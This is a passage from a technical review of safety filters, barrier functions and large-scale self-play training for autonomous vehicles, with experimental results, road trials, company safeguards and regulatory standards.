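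The design responds to the complaint about over-caution. Rong and colleagues argue that a fixed boundary, estimated in advance from recorded driving, can be too restrictive and reduce the reward the car can achieve. They report a higher success rate and shorter completion times than existing methods. However, the switch relies on predicted movements, so a wrong prediction can leave the average-cost policy in control when the car needs a direct correction.

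### Reducing caution with tighter reachable sets

To reduce over-caution, the Munich researchers keep the guarantee but exclude movements that other drivers cannot make or are not allowed to make. This can matter a lot, for example when the ego vehicle needs four seconds to cross a junction and another car is 40 metres from the crossing point on a side road, travelling at 10 metres per second.

If the filter assumes only that no car accelerates at more than 8 metres per second squared, the limit in the urban study, the other car could arrive in 2.2 seconds, so the ego vehicle has to wait. If the filter also assumes that the other driver obeys a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour, the earliest arrival is 2.9 seconds, which is still too soon. If the other driver must give way and the filter relies on this, the ego vehicle can cross.

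Wang and Althoff combine three such assumptions on motorways: each car's acceleration is limited, each car obeys the rules of its lane, including the speed limit and the ban on reversing, and certain cars keep a safe distance from the ego vehicle. A car's reachable set contains only positions that all three assumptions allow. When the filter detects that a driver has broken an assumption, it relaxes or drops that assumption.

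Wang and Althoff use Wang's earlier barrier filter to show that ignoring movements drivers make is dangerous. The filter assumes that cars ahead may brake fully but stay in their lanes. This assumption is adequate for a plan lasting 0.4 seconds, but over one second it failed to cover a real car's lane change. When they extended the filter to longer plans and fed it random actions, the share of drives in which the ego vehicle caused a collision or left the road rose with the length of the plan, while it stayed at zero with their reachable sets.

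There is still little evidence that tighter sets restore normal driving. Wang and Althoff report that their filter did not impair the trained system's performance, but they tested it on motorways, where the losses were already smaller. Krasowski and colleagues expect that adding right-of-way rules would reduce the waiting at junctions. They cite preliminary experiments at the site they had excluded, but give no completion rates. Their filter considers two fallback manoeuvres, braking to a stop or accelerating out of the junction, and they also propose a more capable one.

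More detailed predictions take longer to compute. Wang and Althoff's filter took an average of 473 milliseconds per check, but the car was supposed to make a new plan every 400 milliseconds. Unlike a simulator, a moving car cannot pause while the filter finishes. Wang and Althoff expect to save time by removing the Python parts of their software.

Each added traffic rule also weakens the filter's guarantee. In the junction example, the ego vehicle crosses safely only if the other driver gives way. If that driver does not, the study would count any resulting collision as one the ego vehicle did not cause.

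## Does the limit need to hold during training?

A collision in a simulator hurts nobody, so enforcing the distance limit during simulated training needs a justification other than preventing injuries. Enforcing it also slows training. In the Munich masking experiment, checking every action made a training step almost 50 times slower.

### Reasons to enforce the limit from the start

The limit most clearly needs to hold during training when researchers train or fine-tune policies on real vehicles, as some do, because an exploratory action can injure someone. A car that keeps learning in traffic is also hard to validate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate in their RSS paper that showing a rate of one death per billion hours from mileage alone would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that the count must restart whenever the planning software changes, which in a learning car happens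 with every update. Engineers can verify a filter that enforces the limit just once if it stays the same while the policy changes.

Even in a simulator, a filter can reduce the amount of practice a system needs. A car that travels at 10 metres per second and needs 6.25 metres to stop will crash whatever it does once it is 5 metres from a stationary car. The actions it tries in the last half-second all lead to much the same score, so the system learns little from comparing them. A filter keeps the car in situations where its choices still affect the outcome. The filtered motorway systems in Munich learned in a third of the steps that unfiltered ones needed, but the filter's checks were so slow that training took longer overall.

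A policy trained without a filter may also drive awkwardly once a designer adds one. Suppose the policy has learned to follow 20 metres behind other cars at 25 metres per second, and the filter enforces a headway of 1.8 seconds, or 45 metres. The filter repeatedly overrides actions that would close the gap, so the car drives at a distance that was rare in training, while the policy still plans lane changes as if the car could move closer. In Kalweit and colleagues' experiment, a car that applied its constraints only when choosing actions never changed lanes. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *CBF-RL* that a policy that doesn't account for its filter can behave too conservatively.

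This awkwardness affects how well the car drives but not how safe it is. A filter's safety proof holds for any policy, even an untrained one, so a filter added after training protects other road users just as well as one used from the start.

### What a filtered policy does not learn

A filter also removes crashes from the training data, and an agent can learn from crashes. The offline highway agent trained without failures, for example, never learned to avoid collisions. In *Learn With Imagination*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) ask how an agent can learn to avoid unsafe situations if it never experiences them. Cheng and colleagues addressed the problem of a learner that assigns the reward for the filter's corrected action to the action the policy requested. Such a learner gets no sign that the requested action was dangerous.

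Sun and colleagues' solution is to charge the policy an "imaginary cost" for what would have happened without the filter:

imaginary cost = φ(after the requested action) − φ(after the corrected action)

Here φ is positive when the car is outside the safe set. It could be the gap the car needs to stop without breaking the limit, minus the actual gap. In the earlier example of a car 9 metres from an obstacle, holding speed for an eighth of a second would leave the car half a metre short of the gap it needs, so φ would be 0.5. The filter instead brakes at about 3 metres per second squared, just enough to leave φ at zero. The imaginary cost is 0.5 metres, and the policy learns that its request was unsafe without the car leaving the safe set.

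Sun and colleagues prove that if the imaginary cost never rises above zero during a filtered drive, the same policy would complete that drive safely without the filter, because the filter never had to act. The proof does not cover policies whose imaginary cost is zero only on average.

The method was tested on simulated robots, including a rolling point and a four-legged walker, which had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The robots broke no constraints during training, and their costs fell close to zero in regular tests without the filter. A learner with the same filter but no imaginary cost kept relying on the filter. The method assumes an exact model of the robot and at most one dangerous obstacle at a time, and dense traffic often breaks the second assumption.

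### Training with a filter and driving without one

Yang and colleagues combine a barrier filter with a safety reward during training, so that the policy can later run without the filter. Written for a single acceleration, the safety reward is

min(ḣ + κh, 0) + exp(−(a_requested − a_filtered)²/σ²) − 1

where h and κ are the barrier function and its rate, as before, ḣ is the rate of change of h under the requested action, and σ is a scale that the designer chooses. The first term is zero if the request satisfies the barrier condition and negative otherwise. The rest is zero if the filter leaves the request unchanged, and approaches −1 as the correction grows.

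In the earlier cruise-control example, the policy's output was an acceleration of +1 metre per second squared, and the filter instead braked at 1.39. The first term would be −4.3 and the rest about −0.8 if σ is 2. The policy's output lowers its reward even though the car carried out the safe action.

In their main comparison, a point had to cross a flat area and reach a goal without touching obstacles or walls. They trained four versions and tested them on more than 1,000 random layouts. The table shows how often each version succeeded, and dashes mark combinations they did not test.

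| Added during training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 51.4% |
| Safety reward | – | 91.9% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the filter did very well until the researchers switched the filter off. It then did worse than the policy trained without one, which suggests that it had learned to depend on the filter's corrections.

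The safety reward removed most of this dependence. The reward alone performed almost as well as the filter and reward together, and the 0.8-percentage-point difference could easily be chance. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the motion, the combination had a clearer advantage, at 91.7 per cent against 87.6. The filter helped mainly during training, when both filtered versions learned faster and avoided violations.

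Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in simulation and ran it in the real world without a filter. It walked around obstacles even when its speed commands would have taken it into them, and it climbed stairs with 30-centimetre steps that a policy trained without the barrier could not climb. They tested only navigation tasks and a humanoid robot, not cars. The simulated point could change its velocity instantly, so it needed no braking distance.

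Together, these experiments help to compare three arrangements:

- **Filter in training and in use.** This protects other road users throughout, but the policy may become dependent on the filter, as the 38.7 per cent result shows. The car must also run the filter's calculations in time.
- **Filter only in use.** This gives the same protection on the road and lets the policy learn from simulated crashes. The dashes in the table correspond to this arrangement, so the experiment does not show how awkwardly such a policy would drive.
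- **Filter only in training.** This prevents violations while the policy learns but guarantees nothing afterwards. Even with the safety reward, the policy failed in 7.3 per cent of layouts once the filter was off.

Yang and colleagues want to remove the filter because humanoid robots have limited computing power and noisy estimates of their own state. A car can carry a larger computer and can do more damage, so the case for removing its filter is weaker.

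### Large-scale practice with penalties alone

A policy can also learn to avoid collisions in simulation without any distance limit. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one at Apple through self-play, in which a system learns by interacting with copies of itself. In the simulator, Gigaflow, one neural network controlled every car, cyclist and pedestrian, and learned from all their experiences.

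The simulator drew most of the reward's penalty weights at random for each road user, so some drove cautiously and others recklessly.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the final goal | 1 |
| Collision | −(weight + 0.1 × speed in m/s), with a weight from 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −(0 to 3) |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −(0 to 1) |
| Harsh acceleration or jerk, per limit exceeded | −(0 to 0.1) |
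| Driving along the lane at more than 2.5 m/s | 0.0025 per second |

Smaller terms covered lane position, reversing and elapsed time. No term depended on the distance to other road users, so passing a cyclist at 5 centimetres brought no larger penalty than passing at 2 metres.

Even the highest collision penalty is only 4 at 10 metres per second, equal to the reward for four waypoints. With a discount factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step, reaching the next waypoint three seconds sooner adds about 0.01 to the discounted reward. If only that waypoint and the penalty counted, a car would gain by accepting a crash risk of up to one in 400 to save three seconds. The trained cars crashed far less often than this, perhaps because speed and safety rarely conflicted in the simulator.

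Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights in the simulator to 10 seconds, because a learner that discounts future rewards may run a long red light and take the penalty instead of waiting.

Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving. It took less than 10 days on eight graphics processors and cost less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 in total.

The policy then beat the best earlier systems on three benchmarks without training on any of them. On nuPlan, which uses recorded city traffic, it scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier method. On Waymax, which uses Waymo's recordings, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. The researchers judged that it could have avoided only five of these collisions and was at fault in those five. They attributed the rest to the simulated traffic or to scenes that began with a collision.

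In a separate endurance test, the cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between collisions or departures from the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for drivers in the United States, and as many as one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco.

The endurance test was easier than training. Every car had the highest collision penalty, responded predictably to its controls and made 15 decisions per second instead of about three. The researchers also made the cars perceive vehicles as 10 centimetres larger on each side, which added a small safety distance.

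### Later attempts

Later systems have improved on some of these results, also without a distance limit. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) uses real road layouts and adds roadworks, crashed vehicles, jaywalkers and rule-based drivers. Its policy has collision penalties but no fallback planner. It scored 94.19 on nuPlan. For avoiding at-fault collisions, it scored 99.02 out of 100, compared with 98.4 for Gigaflow's policy and 97.90 for a leading rule-based planner. TerraZero's policy still caused a collision in roughly one scene in 100.

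*CaRL* (2025) reports a nuPlan score of 93.1 with a thousandth of Gigaflow's training data, so the benchmark scores do not show that training at Gigaflow's scale is necessary. Self-play may not be essential either, since *DriveZero* (2026) found that it had no consistent advantage over training one car at a time. But nuPlan and Waymax scenes last only 8 to 14 seconds, so these benchmarks provide little evidence about rare crashes.

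In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce the approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it on a real car. Their better model trained on only 57 years of simulated driving and had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's. It collided in 2.20 per cent of Waymax scenes, compared with 0.43 per cent for Gigaflow. The researchers consider their model's collision rate too high for real roads.

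### How far scale solves the sampling problem

The RSS paper's target is one death per billion hours. Gigaflow's 17.5 years between incidents is about 153,000 hours, so incidents occurred about 6,500 times as often as the target allows deaths. But an incident could be as minor as a slight scrape or a wheel off the road, so the two figures count different events.

Human crash figures allow a rough conversion from incidents to fatal accidents. The RSS paper assumes one fatal accident per million hours of human driving and an average speed of 30 miles per hour. With one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, that gives about 58 reported crashes per fatal one. If one in 58 simulated incidents were fatal, there would be one fatal incident per 9 million hours, which is better than the human rate but about 110 times the target. The true rate could be much lower, because the simulated cars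 averaged only about 20 kilometres per hour and many incidents may have been trivial.

Scale makes rare events much cheaper to observe. One Gigaflow training run covers about 83 million hours, so 12 runs would cover about a billion hours for less than $100,000. But with the penalty of 10¹⁰ in Lemma 3, overcoming the noise would take more than 3,000 runs.

Self-play makes dangerous situations common, so the learner doesn't have to wait for rare crashes. Gigaflow temporarily blinds some drivers to other vehicles and makes others brake without warning. In Sisask and colleagues' training, 49 per cent of collisions involved at least one car with a collision weight below 0.1, although only about 19 per cent of all pairs included such a car. Gigaflow also discards the roughly 80 per cent of samples whose results were close to the learner's predictions, which concentrates training on the samples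 it predicted less well.

Large-scale simulation therefore solves much of the sampling problem for crashes that the simulator can reproduce. A penalty can work as long as crashes are common in training, even if they are rare on real roads.

### What simulator errors leave unanswered

More simulated driving does not help if the simulator is wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy. Even if a simulator correctly predicts one policy's accident rate, a new policy might, once in 100 million cases, do something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulator does not model that confusion, the crash never appears in the results, however long the simulation runs. Training changes the policy repeatedly, so a simulator's accuracy for an early version is little evidence of its accuracy for the final one.

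Basing the simulator on recorded traffic does not fully solve this problem. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) considers a simulation of 10 billion miles built from 100 million miles of road data. An event that happens once per 100 million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from those data. There may be many different events this rare, so together they could be common on the road.

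A further weakness of self-play is that the policy learns to cooperate with copies of itself. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that self-play can produce driving conventions that work well but are incompatible with how people drive. Sisask and colleagues found an example when they set up 63 encounters in which a car on a side road should give way to one on a main road. There were no collisions, but the main-road car gave way in 59 per cent of cases. Two copies of the policy can avoid a collision this way, but a human on the main road would expect to go first.

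Gigaflow's results also depend on the surrounding traffic. The five avoidable, at-fault collisions on Waymax occurred in about 98 hours of driving, or one every 20 hours. Among cautious copies of itself, the policy had one incident every 153,000 hours. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the Waymax scenes include many difficult interactions and some faulty data, but they differ too much to treat the 153,000-hour figure as a forecast for real roads.

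Perception errors are another gap. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and largely left out the perception system. They say transfer to real vehicles must come before any claims about road performance. Sisask and colleagues gave their policy perfect observations and plan to add hidden objects and detection errors.

A developer can train a driving policy through large-scale practice and apply a filter only when the vehicle is in use. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving lorries, says it trains its policy through self-play and then screens the policy's proposed paths with collision checks before the lorry follows one. The checks do not need a realistic simulation of human behaviour if they use limits on how other vehicles can move, such as a maximum braking rate. Engineers can test such a limit against measurements more easily than they can validate an entire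 simulated driver, but the checks still depend on the vehicle detecting other road users.

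## What real vehicles show

Few experiments on real vehicles have combined on-road learning with a distance limit. When cars learned on the road, a person prevented collisions. Vehicles with a distance limit used either hand-designed controllers or policies learned in a simulator.

### Learning on the road under supervision

Kendall and colleagues trained a small electric car entirely on the road, starting from a random policy, and used a simulator only to choose settings for the learning algorithm. The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 kilometres per hour. The safety driver's interventions limited what the car could do on the road. They carried no explicit penalty, but they worked as one in the learning because the car lost all the reward it could have earned on the rest of the road.

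The best version first compressed the camera image into a short list of numbers. After 11 training episodes, which took 15 minutes, it drove the whole 250 metres without an intervention. A version that learned from the raw image trained for 35 episodes and still needed one intervention in its test. A car that drove straight ahead at constant speed needed one every 22.7 metres.

The car learned to stay in its lane, but it did not learn to keep its distance from other vehicles because the road was empty. When another driver wanted to use the road, the researchers abandoned the episode and restored the policy to its earlier state.

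Kendall and colleagues point out that interventions become rarer as the car improves, which leaves the system with less to learn from. A crash penalty has the same weakness, since crashes also become rarer. In their simulator, ending episodes more conservatively produced a better policy. This fits the theoretical case for penalising early signs of failure.

At Tianjin University, Li and colleagues trained their vehicle without a reward. Whenever a supervisor took over, the system gave the supervisor's action a value of 1 and its own action a value of −1. The usual learning updates then spread these values to situations where nobody had intervened. The vehicle was given no minimum distance to keep, so the supervisor decided what was too close.

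The supervisor took over less often until about step 50,000, when the vehicle began to meet more pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic. Takeovers then rose sharply and fell again by step 60,000. After training, the vehicle also handled a second route, including a junction with heavy traffic. Li and colleagues plot how often the supervisor took over but not how close the vehicle came to anyone, so we can't tell from their results whether it would have met a distance limit.

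They also ran the method in a simulator, with a person ready to take over at a steering wheel. The system collided about 32 times in 50,000 training steps, roughly a twelfth as often per step as the best standard algorithm. The supervisor drove for about 30 per cent of the steps. When a person drove all 50,000 steps, there were still 23 collisions. Human supervision therefore prevented most collisions, but it did not enforce a constraint at every step.

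*DRARL* (2025) aims to improve self-driving cars automatically and continually during road tests by using the reasons for disengagements, the moments when automated driving ends and a person takes over. It cites earlier work by Cao and colleagues on "confidence-aware" learning and on learning from a single disengagement. Violations of a minimum-distance limit could supply more such data, since a car can record them even when the driver does not react.

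### A barrier constraint trained in simulation

*Model-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Control Barrier Function* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reported up to four times fewer constraint violations and 3.36 times faster learning than earlier methods. Both figures come from simulation, though the researchers also tried the trained policy on a real car.

The system must cross a simulated six-lane junction. Two circles represent each vehicle, and the centres of the ego vehicle's circles must stay a minimum distance from those of every other vehicle. The method builds a barrier condition into training instead of filtering actions. It uses a model of the traffic to predict the margin above the minimum distance three steps ahead, because the controls take that long to affect the car's position. In one version, at least 34 per cent of the current margin must remain after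 three steps. Another version starts at 73 per cent and relaxes this when the predicted violations are too large.

The table shows averages per episode. A return closer to zero is better.

| Method | Constraint violation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition, adjustable | 0.169 | −1.052 |
| Barrier condition, fixed | 0.374 | −0.769 |
| Ordinary distance constraint, with a traffic model | 0.493 | −0.785 |
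| Constrained policy optimization | 0.646 | −0.735 |

The "four times fewer" figure compares the first row with the last. Ma and colleagues measure how far the car intrudes on the minimum distance, not the number of violations, so a method could improve its score by making violations less severe without making them less frequent. The reduction is about two-thirds compared with the other method that uses a traffic model. The adjustable version also had the worst return.

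The figure of 3.36 measures how much simulated driving the barrier methods needed to reach certain returns, compared with the ordinary distance constraint. It does not measure how quickly the methods became safe.

Ma and colleagues tested the trained policy on the road in a Changan CS55, a production car, at a two-lane junction. The surrounding vehicles were simulated, and software sent their positions to the car. In nine cases, the car slowed down, stopped, accelerated or steered around the virtual traffic. The researchers describe these manoeuvres but report no figures for constraint violations.

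The test shows that the policy can control a real car, but not that the car can detect other vehicles or that real drivers hold their speed, as the model assumes. Ma and colleagues write that their approach can learn without violating real-world safety constraints, but acknowledge that violations still happened because the method solves its optimisation problem only approximately. Even an exact solution would permit some violations, because the constraint applies to an average over the actions that the policy might choose.

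### Learned cruise control on Interstate 24

In November 2022, the CIRCLES project put 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to try to smooth stop-and-go waves, the jams that arise from the way people drive. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-layer system in which a central server sends suggested speeds to the cars, and a controller in each car determines how to follow the suggestion given the traffic around it.

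The second layer could use learned or conventional controllers. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned ones, which were trained in simulation and then deployed on the road. They controlled only speed, so a person still had to steer.

Different car models kept their distance in different ways. In the Nissan Rogue and Cadillac XT5, the controller could only change the settings of the car's own adaptive cruise control, so the learned policy acted on the car only through the manufacturer's software. In the Toyota RAV4, the controller commanded the acceleration directly and needed its own safeguard.

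Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give such a safeguard for a learned controller that they developed for the same motorway. It overrides the policy and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the most the controller allows, whenever the gap is at or below

6 × (1.133 × own speed + 1 − speed of the car ahead)

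with speeds in metres per second and the gap in metres. The rule keeps the time to collision above six seconds, after exaggerating the ego vehicle's speed slightly. Without the exaggeration, it would require no gap at all between two cars travelling at the same speed. With it, the required gap is 30 metres when both travel at 30 metres per second.

The safeguard was active during training, and the policy lost reward whenever the safeguard triggered. The policy also lost reward for leaving a long gap, because that would otherwise have been an easy way to drive smoothly.

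Lichtlé and colleagues chose the numbers by rule of thumb, and the resulting safeguard cannot prevent every collision. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, 30 metres apart, and the car ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It stops after 56 metres, which leaves the ego vehicle 86 metres to stop. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle needs 150 metres, even if it responds at once. The safeguard prevents a collision here only if the car ahead brakes at no more than 3.75 metres per second squared. If the car ahead brakes harder, a driver or a separate emergency system would have to intervene.

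Sensor range is another limit. According to Lee and colleagues, the cars could detect a vehicle ahead only up to about 80 to 100 metres away. A car travelling at 25 metres per second needs 104 metres to stop at the safeguard's braking rate, so it could not stop in time for a stationary queue.

Lichtlé and colleagues tested their controller in simulation, using speeds recorded on the motorway. When 4 per cent of the vehicles used the controller, fuel economy improved by more than 15 per cent in traffic with many stop-and-go waves. The road trial was also meant to smooth traffic and did not compare distance rules. Jang and colleagues show that learned controllers can drive in ordinary traffic, outside simulation, but a trial of this design cannot show how many collisions the safeguards prevented.

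### A distance filter on a real truck

The clearest road evidence about a distance limit comes from a heavy truck whose cruise controller was designed by hand rather than learned. In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) added a barrier filter that overrode the controller when the controller did not brake hard enough. The truck had no trailer, and a person steered.

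The required distance in metres was

2 + 1.1v + 0.6v_L + 0.03v² − 0.03v·v_L − 0.03v_L²

where v is the truck's speed and v_L the speed of the vehicle ahead, in metres per second. When both travel at 16 metres per second, the truck must keep 21.5 metres away.

The researchers recorded a lead vehicle braking hard and sent the recording to the truck as if the vehicle were in front of it. Every test therefore used the same emergency, and the truck could break the limit without hitting anything.

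The filter kept the truck at the required distance in simulation but consistently failed to on the road. The proof assumes that the truck accelerates exactly as commanded, but the real truck's acceleration lagged behind the command and at times differed from it by about 4 metres per second squared. A truck that starts to brake half a second late at 16 metres per second stops 8 metres further on, which is more than a third of the required gap. When the researchers added the measured error to their simulation, the filter failed there too.

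They corrected the problem by making the filter brake harder than the original condition requires. The extra braking is

s/(ε₀e^(λh))

where h is the margin above the required distance and s is the rate at which that distance grows with the truck's speed. The designer chooses ε₀ and λ. A smaller ε₀ means more extra braking, and a larger λ concentrates it near the limit. When both vehicles travel at 16 metres per second, s is 1.58 seconds. With ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, the truck brakes an extra 3.2 metres per second squared at the limit but only 0.4 when it has 5 metres to spare.

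Alan and colleagues ran each of nine settings three times. In five settings, the truck kept the required distance in every run. The table shows six of the nine. The third column shows how far beyond its normal 25-metre gap the truck drove before the emergency. The last two columns give the smallest margin in the tests and the smallest margin the proof guarantees. A negative number means the truck was too close.

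| ε₀ | λ | Extra gap (m) | Smallest margin in tests (m) | Guaranteed margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 25.4 | 22.1 | −40.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.7 | 1.0 | −202.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −253.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 4.3 | 0.8 | −7.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 0.4 | −4.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 | −1.3 | −3.8 |

The safest setting doubled the normal gap to about 50 metres. At several others, the truck kept the limit with less than 5 metres to spare, so the correction did not have to make it very cautious. However, the proof does not guarantee the original limit at any of these settings. With ε₀ = 4 and λ = 0, it allows the truck to be 202.5 metres too close, which is meaningless when the required distance is about 20 metres. With ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, the guarantee is useful because a designer could add 4.4 metres to the required distance and be sure of keeping the original one, provided the error stays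 within the assumed bound.

That bound was 4.5 metres per second squared, slightly more than the largest error the researchers measured. A learning system could exceed it, because an untrained policy may switch abruptly between accelerating and braking, causing larger errors than a smooth hand-designed controller would. The tests covered only one braking event, so other emergencies might need different settings.

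A filter around a learned policy would have the same problem if its model of the vehicle left out such delays.

### What companies disclose about their safeguards

Mobileye's page on RSS lists five principles, which cover following distance, cut-ins, right of way, limited visibility and emergencies. In an emergency, the car must leave its lane if that avoids a crash without causing another. The page predates the 2022 IEEE standard, which it describes as forthcoming.

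These rules do not depend on how the car chooses its actions, so they could apply to a learned policy or a conventional planner. Mobileye's page does not explain how the rules interact with its own planner. The required gap depends heavily on the braking rates and response time, but the page gives no values for them.

Mobileye has published the RSS formula, so outsiders can check it. They could also follow a car that uses RSS and measure the gaps it leaves. But a long gap might come from the planner's own caution, and a short one might be safe under the company's parameters. To find out whether the limit works as described, they would need those parameters and a record of when the limit changed the car's behaviour.

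A diagram in NVIDIA's product brief for Halos, its safety system for automated vehicles, shows a learned model that turns sensor data into a driving plan, alongside a conventional system with separate perception, prediction and planning. Safety guardrails sit between these systems and the car's controls, and the car follows either a validated plan from the learned model or a fallback plan. The structure resembles a safety filter with a fallback manoeuvre. A guardrail could enforce a minimum distance, but the diagram does not specify one.

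On its website, NVIDIA presents the combination of classical and learned models as a way to ensure the safety of the whole system. The company also runs a lab that inspects how its partners integrate Halos into their products. ANAB, a national accreditation body in the United States, has accredited the lab. Partners receive a report and a certificate they can use when applying for vehicle approval. These documents give regulators more to examine than a diagram, but the lab belongs to the company whose technology it inspects. The public also cannot learn from a certificate how close a particular car may come to a cyclist.

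PlusAI's collision checks for self-driving lorries follow a similar pattern. These descriptions suggest that companies see a use for safeguards outside the learned policy, but don't show how often the safeguards act or how many collisions they prevent.

### China's new safety standard

China issued its first mandatory national standard for the safety of automated driving, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to *自动驾驶技术的安全性如何？*, an article by the motoring account 车市新探 (2026) on the Chinese portal Sina, the main requirements are that an automated system drive at least as well as a competent and attentive human driver and create no unreasonable risks for its users or others.

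The summary describes required outcomes and procedures but mentions no following distances. The standard itself may still contain some, since UN Regulation 157 also refers to a competent and careful human driver and includes a table of minimum gaps. According to Mobileye, the China ITS Industry Alliance adopted a standard in 2019 that uses RSS to define the minimum safe distance, dangerous situations and the proper response.

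Under the new standard, manufacturers must submit a safety case, a structured file of evidence that the system is safe. According to 车市新探, the file includes the hazard analysis, the conditions in which the system may operate, the system's response to faults and the test data. Inspectors examine the manufacturer's safety processes and the safety case, then run tests to confirm the results. A manufacturer that relies on a distance limit could use the safety case to justify its assumptions about braking and response times.

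The rules on validation matter more for learning systems. Manufacturers must not use delivered cars as test platforms, and they must finish validating every function before delivery. A car that keeps changing its policy during customers' journeys probably could not meet these rules. A manufacturer could still collect data from customers' cars, train a new policy elsewhere and validate it before release.

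### What crash records can and cannot show

Companies often support their safety claims with fleet statistics. 车市新探 repeats a figure for Pony.ai's robotaxis in Shenzhen, which reportedly have about a tenth of the accident rate of human drivers, and mentions 500,000 hours of driverless operation. Even if the accident figure is right, it does not measure how much a distance limit contributed.

A robotaxi differs from a human driver in many ways. It has different sensors, cannot be impaired by alcohol, may avoid bad weather and drives only where the company allows. The company also decides how fast it drives and how often to update its software. Any of these differences could explain a lower crash rate. If every car in the fleet always uses the same distance limit, there are no otherwise similar cars without the limit to compare them with.

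A distance limit can prevent some crashes and cause others. A longer gap gives the car more room to stop, but it may encourage other drivers to cut in. A filter that brakes suddenly may keep the car from hitting the one ahead but cause the one behind to hit it. These effects can cancel out in a total crash count, so the limit might appear to do nothing.

Crashes are also rare. *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) cites an estimate by Kalra and Paddock that establishing the safety of an automated driving system with the desired confidence would take billions of kilometres of road tests. Half a million hours is far too little to measure a death rate, because at the rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume, one fatal accident per million hours, human drivers would have a 61 per cent chance of completing those hours without one.

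Measuring the effect of a single component takes even more driving. Suppose a fleet has one crash per million kilometres, and a fifth of its crashes are collisions with the car ahead. A distance limit that halves these collisions would lower the total crash rate by only 10 per cent. The table shows how far two groups of cars, one with the limit and one without, would each have to drive to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. The last row assumes that gaps shorter than the required distance occur once per 100 kilometres without the limit and half as often with it.

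| Event counted | Per million km, without limit | Per million km, with limit | Driving needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 billion km |
| Collisions with the car ahead | 0.2 | 0.1 | 240 million km |
| Gaps that are too short | 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,700 km |

Short gaps are by far the easiest to study. The work would require somewhat more driving than the table suggests, because short gaps tend to cluster in dense traffic, but a small test fleet could still do it. However, researchers would also have to show that fewer short gaps lead to fewer collisions, and data on collisions are scarce.

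A company could learn more from its existing fleet by recording every intervention. Each record would need to include the gap, both speeds, the action the policy requested and the action the car carried out. Engineers could then simulate the requested action to estimate whether it would have led to a collision. The estimate would be most reliable over the first second or so. After that, it would depend increasingly on how the simulated drivers react.

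A randomised trial would avoid much of this guesswork. A company could randomly assign each car one of two distance limits every day and leave the rest of the software unchanged. One limit might be based on the car ahead braking at up to 6 metres per second squared, and the other on up to 8. At 25 metres per second, with the RSS values given earlier, the required gaps would be 45 and 58 metres. If the company considers both settings safe, nobody has to ride in an unprotected car, but the trial would not measure the effect of having a limit at all.

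Researchers can drive a real vehicle among virtual traffic, as the truck and Changan experiments did, and run the same emergency with and without the filter that enforces the distance limit. Because the traffic is virtual, a failure injures nobody. These tests include the real brakes and their delays, but not how the vehicle perceives other vehicles or how their drivers react.

Roadside data could capture how other drivers react. The trial on Interstate 24 coincided with the opening of I-24 MOTION, a four-mile stretch of road that records the detailed movements of every vehicle on it. Because such records cover the traffic behind a car as well as ahead of it, researchers could use them to measure whether a longer gap attracts more cut-ins and how hard the drivers behind have to brake when a filter intervenes.
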